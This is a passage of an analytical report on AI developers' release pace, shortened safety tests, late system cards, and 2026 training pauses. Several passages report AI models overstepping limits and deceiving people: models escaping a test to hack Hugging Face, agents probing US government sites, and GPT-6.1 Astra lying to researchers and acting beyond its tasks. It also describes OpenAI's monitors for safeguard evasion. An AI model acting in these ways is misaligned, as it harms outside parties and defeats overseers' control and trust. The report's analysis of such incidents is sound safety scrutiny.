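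Microsoft acted more to challenge a rival than to answer one. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Satya Nadella decided that OpenAI's technology was ready, and he pushed every product team to adopt it. Months before Microsoft launched its chatbot, ethicists and other employees warned in writing that it could spread disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines for responsible AI.

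In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and it laid off the remaining members in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

Nadella welcomed the contest. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said of Google (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). In March, another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes by a matter of weeks. The email shows how a senior executive was thinking about speed, though it cannot explain the decision to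 launch Bing, which came about a month earlier. Later that year, Nadella attributed his remark about Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply a new procedure for detecting catastrophic risks, and the safety team had one week to do it. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some of the team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

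A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that the timing was "squeezed" but that a week was enough. In the weeks before, the team had held practice runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

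The fallback matters more than the number of days because a test protects people only if a bad result can change what the company releases. By this account, a bad result could have changed the release, whereas Bard's reviewers apparently had no such power. But OpenAI also warned its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews results and advises leaders, that it would have little time to analyze them.

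The role of competition is less clear. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the conference may have influenced the date. But the people who spoke to the Post blamed OpenAI's leaders for the deadline and did not mention Google.

Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future, but eleven months after the launch, the Financial Times reported that testing times had become shorter. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and that one current tester called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)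 gives the same account, but all three articles summarize the Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate one another.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. That did not answer how long the tests had taken. OpenAI could reasonably argue that GPT-4 needed longer testing because it was a much bigger step than most of its later models. But some of the people complaining had done the testing themselves, so they were in a good position to know whether it needed more time.

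### Late and missing safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on March 25, 2025, and promoted it as its most capable model. The model card, Google's name for a system card, came 22 days later, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, but the dates are easy to check. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) report that Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, but did not answer their questions about whether British or American government evaluators had tested it too.

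Gemini's head of product said Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". Google had used much the same label for Bard. Employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that the company's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if they called it an experiment. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers later asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. That definition would make the label irrelevant.

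The card was six pages long when it came out. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Other developers had similar lapses that year. OpenAI published the system card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the product. It declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Safety researchers criticized Meta's report on Llama 4 as short and thin.

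xAI went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Musk had long warned that AI was more "dangerous than nukes", and in March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism. A researcher at OpenAI, Boaz Barak, pointed out that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes such reports. Marks and Barak both worked for competitors, and OpenAI's own record that year was poor, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing.

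xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date August 20, about six weeks after the launch. Because the date is marked as the last update, xAI may have published a first version somewhat earlier.

A company can test a model properly and still publish the results late, but until it publishes them, outsiders have to take its word for the tests. Writing up finished tests is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a launch, so a company that fails to do even this gives outsiders little reason to expect a larger one. These lapses are harder to blame on a particular rival. Bankston argued that they show companies releasing models too quickly in a rush for dominance, but neither Google nor xAI has tied its late report to another company's launch.

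### Code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Thirteen days later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2025) compared the declaration with the alarm at Google three years before. Altman delayed advertising and other projects so that more people and computing power could go to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. The company put off advertising revenue in order to compete harder, so the delay was not restraint.

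OpenAI's executives told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. In Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025), she and her colleagues said that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo.

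The Verge's sources gave a different account, saying that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in December to December 9 (Sun, 2025). Both accounts may be largely true, since a model that took many months to build can still be released two weeks early.

According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later release date so they could improve the model. The article does not mention safety tests. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The episode is good evidence that a rival's launch can change a company's priorities within two weeks, but it does little to show that OpenAI cut its precautions.

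Altman also seems to have overestimated the threat from Gemini 3, which had less of an impact on ChatGPT than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Nadella had likewise expected too much from Bing. These mistakes matter because a firm's willingness to wait depends on how much its leaders think they would lose by waiting. If they routinely exaggerate the damage a rival's product will do, they will race even when they have time to be careful.

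### Four models in seven weeks

By 2026, Google was releasing models so often that any one of them is hard to match to a particular rival's move. It released four of its small, fast Flash models in 106 days between May and early September (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). The last came only three weeks after the one before it. In the autumn the pace roughly doubled. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

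Google was trying to catch up. In September, its best available model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis' index of AI capability, and Meta's chief AI officer mocked it online, writing "gemini who?" Sergey Brin had already urged staff in a memo to close the gap with competitors on AI agents, according to reporting that Shao cites. He also described better coding models as a step toward AI that can improve itself.

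That autumn, Amodei was arguing that companies should pace the frontier, meaning slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Google's schedule shows no sign of having slowed in response. Anthropic had kept advancing too, since its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above Neon, as did OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

But a count of releases can exaggerate how fast the technology is moving. Neon scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon, the model it followed, and its main attraction was that it cost about 17% less per task. The Gemini 4 line-up that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced includes models at three prices and speeds. Four variations on one design probably need less new testing than four separate designs would. None of these accounts describes Google skipping a safety step.

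### The cases compared

| Launch | Rival's move | Safety step in question | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | None: Microsoft planned it before ChatGPT | Unevenly enforced guidelines; ethics team broken up | Current and former employees; internal documents | Hundreds of people still worked on ethics |
| Bard, March 2023 | ChatGPT, 111 days earlier | Lower bar for fairness; advice to block the launch removed | Recording, internal messages, unnamed staff, a named manager | It was a limited experiment, and the manager had added risks |
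| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference, one day later | Tests squeezed into a week | Three unnamed people; a company representative | A week was enough, but future tests would get more time |
| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | General competition | Tests cut from months to days | Eight unnamed people | Pointed to its updated framework |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | General competition | Model card 22 days late | Public record | Google had tested the model before release |
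| Grok 4, July 2025 | None identified | No system card at launch | Public record | Card dated August 20 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days earlier | None reported | Unnamed sources, on the date only | The model had been in the works for months |
| Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | General competition | None reported | Public record, on the pace only | None needed |

Bard is the only case with good evidence both that a rival's product drove the launch and that the company relaxed a safety standard to launch on time. The shortened test for GPT-4o is well documented, but the rival's influence is a guess. There is good evidence that a rival drove the launch of GPT-5.2, but whether the company relaxed a safety standard for it is a guess.

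These cases are also weak evidence of how often companies cut corners. Journalists wrote about most of them because something had gone wrong or because employees were angry enough to talk. Employees don't leak memos about an extra month of testing, so the cases can't show whether such careful launches are common or very rare. Some cut corners may also go unreported, because a company with loyal staff and strict confidentiality rules may reduce its testing without anyone outside finding out.

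### More published tests, shorter intervals

In early 2023, much of what outsiders knew about Bard's risk review came from leaks. Developers now publish far more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight of them had disclosed about their tests for dangerous abilities. It records that Anthropic ran its final tests for biological risk on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. This detail bears on the race because a company in a hurry might test an early version and then release a later one.

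Google and xAI, which had the most conspicuous gaps in 2025, have improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate safety report released in the same month as the model, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI's ability to do AI research. Its treatment of models that pursue goals their makers did not intend is more exploratory. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation.

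Criticism may have helped, but a simpler explanation for some of the change is a California law that since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety information with new frontier models. Reports published since then are therefore weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

The intervals between model releases have become much shorter. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship releases from seven American and Chinese developers, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

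| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | 8 days |

These are the gaps between releases by any of the seven companies, so they shrink when more companies join, even if no company speeds up. With a gap of eight days, each company averages about one release every eight weeks.

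The result also depends on what counts as a flagship. *Plotting AI model release cadence* found in June 2026 that releases were accelerating at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google, Meta or DeepSeek, though Google's burst of releases came after this count. The paper was written to check a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, that faster releases would be a sign that AI was helping to build its successors. If that is happening, a company could release models more often without testing them less.

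Counting only models that set a new record avoids some of these problems, and the intervals between those models have shortened. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On that index, 352 days passed between GPT-4 and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus. In the 203 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, five models set new records, or one about every 41 days. The first four were OpenAI's, and the fifth was Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

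Shorter intervals between releases do not prove that tests are shorter. OpenAI told reporters in December 2025 that it develops several releases at once. A company with three models in preparation could test each for twelve weeks and still release one every four weeks, if it had enough testers. Companies seldom disclose how long their tests took, and the best evidence remains the anonymous accounts from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Companies could settle much of the argument by stating in their system cards when testing began and ended, and when they chose the launch day.

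### The case for releasing early

Leaders have a serious argument for launching before a product is perfect. Some faults appear only when many people use a system, and it is better to find them while the system is weak and mistakes do little damage. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Microsoft reasoned similarly when journalists found errors in Bing's answers, telling Fortune (2023) that it expected mistakes during the preview and that feedback was "critical" to improving the models. Another Fortune (2023) article reported that Pichai warned "things will go wrong" when Google opened Bard to a limited number of users.

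The early chatbots give this argument some support. One suggested to a reporter that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife, a fault that a standard checklist would probably have missed. The episode was embarrassing, but it did little lasting harm and gave developers an early warning about long, emotional conversations. If every company had kept its chatbots in the laboratory until 2026, the public might have first met the same problems in much more capable systems.

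The argument that early release helps find a product's faults applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes claim. Google's own employees had already reported that Bard gave dangerous advice about flying, so the company did not need the public to discover it. Early release also does little to help with abilities such as designing a biological weapon, where the first serious misuse could be a catastrophe. Models in 2023 were too weak for this to be a pressing concern, so the case for early release was stronger then than it is now. And the argument gives no reason to withhold a safety report, since users helping to find faults would benefit from knowing which ones the company has already found.

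Learning from users also takes time, because some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up slowly. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI already faced several lawsuits over users' suicides and a new one alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide. When a company replaces a model after three weeks, as Google did with one of its Flash models, the new model is in use before anyone can know whether the old one caused this kind of harm.

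## Models held back and training runs paused

Most of the evidence about hurried launches comes from leaks and complaints from employees, while most of the evidence for restraint comes from the companies' own announcements that they have withheld a model or stopped training. They had few such decisions to announce before 2026. Between April and November of that year, Anthropic limited one model to selected partners, OpenAI dropped another shortly before its planned launch, and the two companies paused training a total of three times.

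### Three early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after working with universities to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. Two researchers had already published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell, and the announcement brought it a lot of publicity.

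In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a more fluent chatbot than Meena, but it gave the public no access apart from a limited demonstration that began in August 2022. This caution hurt Google. Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI, and OpenAI reached the public first. Google then built Bard on a version of LaMDA.

Anthropic similarly decided not to release Claude in 2022, then released it in March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's launch started the arms race that Amodei had feared.

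All three holds ended within four months of someone else releasing a comparable system. Google probably lost its nerve, given that its top lawyer hurried the reviewers along. But a careful company could also end a hold at that point, because withholding a model protects almost nobody once people can get the same abilities elsewhere. Withholding a product therefore works only for a company that is ahead.

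If a company stops training because its own model might break out of a test, a rival's launch does nothing to reduce that danger. The company therefore can't justify restarting by pointing to the launch, as it might when releasing a model it had held back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Withholding a model had become far more expensive by April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's revenue for that quarter exceeded $11.5 billion, according to Liu Xiaojie's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much more the company would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. The partners had access throughout, and other customers could still buy Anthropic's other models.

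Outsiders could check this case better than the one in 2022, because partners had the model and anyone could read its system card. But Anthropic gave up only about two months of general sales of its best model before releasing the record-setting Claude Fable 5 in June. That release broke no promise if Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, since a temporary hold is meant to give a company time to build them.

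The danger in this case fell mainly on people other than Anthropic's customers. A model that is very good at hacking may work well for its buyer while harming whoever the buyer attacks, so Anthropic had less commercial reason to hold it back than it would have had with a faulty product.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, escaped from a closed test onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models that summer, but testers had already given those models internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

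OpenAI responded by immediately stopping all runs of frontier models in its research clusters where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under its Preparedness Framework, this meant slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

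On August 18, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, along with many experiments on Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

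OpenAI also took on a continuing burden by expanding its monitoring, which had covered only some of its training and testing. Automated monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. They look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. They pass suspicious activity to more powerful monitors and, in serious cases, to staff, who should stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

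OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work, and it does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing use.

The monitoring is probably better evidence of restraint than the pause. It is an installment cost, meaning one that continues over time, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced something less demanding. OpenAI also said it was moving safety research and alignment research (work on making models behave as people intend) into the newly secured environments first. That partly answers Amodei's question about what anyone would do with extra time. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the 20% and for the order in which the work resumed.

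The pause itself was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem. Some of the work had already resumed when OpenAI announced the pause, and Liu reported that Altman still expected the company to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, within seven weeks of the warning about its hacking abilities. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had promised more testing and security before any release of Astra and may well have delivered both, but outsiders can't tell how much sooner the model would have come out otherwise.

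OpenAI does better when judged on whether it will slow down without its rivals. It slowed some of its work while Anthropic, a competitor with much higher revenue, carried on. Altman wrote that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

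### A second escape and a canceled model

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made to its defenses after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient. On September 20, a model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

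OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026: *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

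This commitment was weaker than it sounds because OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident. OpenAI named no test that a model or safeguard had to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept the commitment when training restarted.

A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Gangwar, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision more cautiously, as holding the model back.

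This is probably OpenAI's best claim to restraint. The company had a finished or nearly finished model that it expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and it gave up the launch just as Google was starting a rapid series of autumn releases.

However, a company that cared only about its customers might have done the same. People who connect an AI agent to their email and files do not want it to lie to them or open apps without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults made it a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives than withholding an obedient model with dangerous skills would have been.

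OpenAI had released an alternative, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Either it had resumed training by then or it built the new model mostly from training done before the pause. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have launched at the start of October, OpenAI gave up at most seven weeks of sales of an upgrade, and GPT-6 Astra remained available throughout.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei described several separate delays affecting different stages of a model's life cycle. Some headlines merged them into one postponed release.

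| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model, from November to at least January | Research and the sale of existing models |
| Hold on general release | Public launches of new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | Development, and the sale of existing models |
| Waiting period (an experiment) | Use of each new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities, for 14 days after training | Other uses of the model |
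| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's own staff | Limited use during further testing |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the next model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had a more specific reason for the release hold, having found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei explained this in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

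Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The transfers may be a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because Anthropic cannot get those people's work back when pretraining starts. They also make it more likely that someone will use the delay to improve safety.

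Outsiders cannot easily verify the pretraining delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop. They would be better placed than an anonymous whistleblower to check, but they would need to see the company's earlier training schedule as well as its current activity, because current activity would look the same if no run had been due to start before January.

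Anthropic has not yet had to maintain its delay while trailing a competitor. Its Claude Fable 5.2 was still the top-ranked model in late November. Anthropic will face a hard decision if a competitor overtakes it before its safeguards are finished. Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he also called stopping infeasible and undesirable, and he did not say what would convince the company that nobody could build AI safely.

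Anthropic's record does not settle the matter either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. He adds that circumstances outsiders cannot easily see sometimes force its decisions.

### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

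The number is so small because research continues. Scientists keep looking for better methods with help from existing models, and they can run experiments on chips that pretraining would have used. When the delayed run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of discoveries, so the next model arrives later but is better than it would have been.

As a rough illustration, suppose 95% of a company's progress comes from work that continues during the six-week delay. The company then loses 5% of 42 days, or about two days of progress. If it also stopped all its research, it would lose the whole six weeks.

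The 14-day waiting period is shorter but has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in force throughout the period in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, it would delay AI systems able to fully automate that research by about 2 weeks, and systems able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.

The wait slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Researchers must keep using an older model for two weeks after they finish a new one, so the following model takes longer to build and its own wait starts later. These delays add up, so a 14-day rule can delay the second milestone by more than 14 days. Amodei wants lawmakers to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small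 improvement to a model.

All these figures are medians from a very uncertain forecast. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and a low estimate for a milder measure supports that case. But the group called Anthropic's 14-day wait non-negligible and said it was good practice for longer ones.

Amodei calls the six weeks very substantial because he measures them against the few months that usually separate American developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half its lead.

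He and the forecasters could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic might launch its next model the full six weeks late while its research is delayed by only a few days. The sacrifice would then be mostly commercial, and Anthropic would lose very little of its research lead. If the delay did erase half that lead, it would also slow Anthropic's progress toward dangerous capabilities by far more than 3 days.

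A short delay can still reduce risk. Nobody can steal a model's weights before training begins, so it makes sense to improve security first. The effect of the six-week delay depends mainly on what the security and alignment teams finish by January.

### Chips, bad publicity and investors

Each of these episodes has at least one explanation that does not depend on concern for other people's safety.

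| Case | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check | What rivals did | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Little, with no product to sell | Smaller versions, then a copy | Others published a copy; full release under three months later | Publicity |
| LaMDA, 2021–2022 | A lead in chatbots, and two developers | Very little | ChatGPT; Bard 111 days later | Fear of embarrassment |
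| Claude, 2022 | Perhaps a lead in consumer AI | Very little | ChatGPT; Claude 104 days later | A young company unready for a mass market |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months of general sales | Partners had the model; long system card | No comparable rival release identified | Shortage of chips |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training; continuing monitoring costs | OpenAI's own account | Anthropic did not pause | Repairs after a security failure |
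| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Up to seven weeks of sales of an upgrade | Press reports about internal tests | Google released four models | A faulty product |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Six weeks on the next model | Embedded evaluators may be able to confirm it | Not yet tested | A normal gap between training runs |

A chip shortage is hard to rule out as the reason Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. It could also explain a pretraining delay, since the same chips can serve paying customers. Anthropic signed a $10 billion deal for computing power in August, according to another Yicai report, so it clearly wanted more, but so does every large developer. A shortage is a poor explanation for OpenAI's August measures, because a company short of computing power would not choose to add a fifth to the cost of running its models.

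The need for repairs better explains OpenAI's behavior. Any company whose software had just broken into another firm's systems would want to secure its laboratory, if only to avoid lawsuits and further embarrassment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and the finding about Astra gave the company a separate reason to slow down. Even so, both of its training pauses followed serious security failures, whereas Anthropic says that no such failure prompted its delay.

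Liu quotes online commenters who called OpenAI's August pause marketing and others who feared safety would become the standard excuse for disappointing training runs. The second suspicion looks weak for Astra, which OpenAI released the next month, but it is harder to dismiss for the company's largest planned run. An outsider could not tell whether OpenAI kept that run on hold because the model was dangerous or because the smaller runs had gone badly.

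Anthropic also had reason to want better press coverage. In November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut.

But publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation at either company. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Employees who tell a reporter about their fears take a personal risk, and stories like this do not flatter their employers, so the concern inside both companies seems to be real.

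Investors usually want speed, so a pause made despite their pressure should be more impressive. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another called the warnings credible. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it had not done more to catch up with Anthropic. These circumstances made a pause harder to afford, but they also made a respectable excuse for weak results more useful.

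Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. By contrast, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical in which evidence of danger forces Anthropic to halt deployment and training while it is two months ahead, and the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value every day.

The rise may have had other causes. Nolan reported that rumors had circulated over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them. But the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage. If a modest delay costs shareholders nothing, it works poorly as a costly signal.

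### Withdrawals and limits from outside

The US government has gone further than any of these companies did by choice. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Customers regained access 19 days later, on July 1. The voluntary measures at OpenAI and Anthropic applied only to training runs or models not yet on general sale, so neither company had to take a working product away from its customers.

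Anthropic had no lawful alternative, but OpenAI's position with GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI initially limited the model's release at the government's request. It could in principle have refused, but that is hard to do when the government can order a model off the market. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. OpenAI gave up some early sales, but it might not have done so without the request.

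Limits on release also leave much of the danger in place. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, and it did so during an OpenAI test. Restricting who could buy the model would not have prevented this, but stronger security around the test might have.

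## Written safety promises and whether they were kept

Executives improvised the pauses of 2026, but their companies already had frontier safety policies that described what might make them stop. These policies match dangerous capabilities with required safeguards. Unlike an improvised pause, a policy commits a company before anyone knows how much it will have to give up. But the company writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them and can change them.

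### How a safety policy works

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets thresholds for four dangers, including known types of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's safety policy starts with a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before it needs extra protection. For weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use one. Staff then look for evidence that a new model can do this, for example by asking it questions that normally only specialists can answer. Since 2024, Anthropic has not fixed these tests in advance. Its staff instead have to argue that a model is far enough below a threshold. This lets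 them use better tests as they appear, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that a model has failed.

Anthropic promises safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold. They include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on the trusted users who can bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and whether to continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger.

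OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and both inform the decision on whether to release it, according to The Decoder.

What a safety policy requires depends on which dangers it covers. OpenAI's policy covers hacking, so the company's finding about Astra in August 2026 obliged it to slow down. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is for hacking, an omission Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have required Anthropic's best-known act of restraint, holding back Mythos Preview.

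### Must a company stop if its rivals do not?

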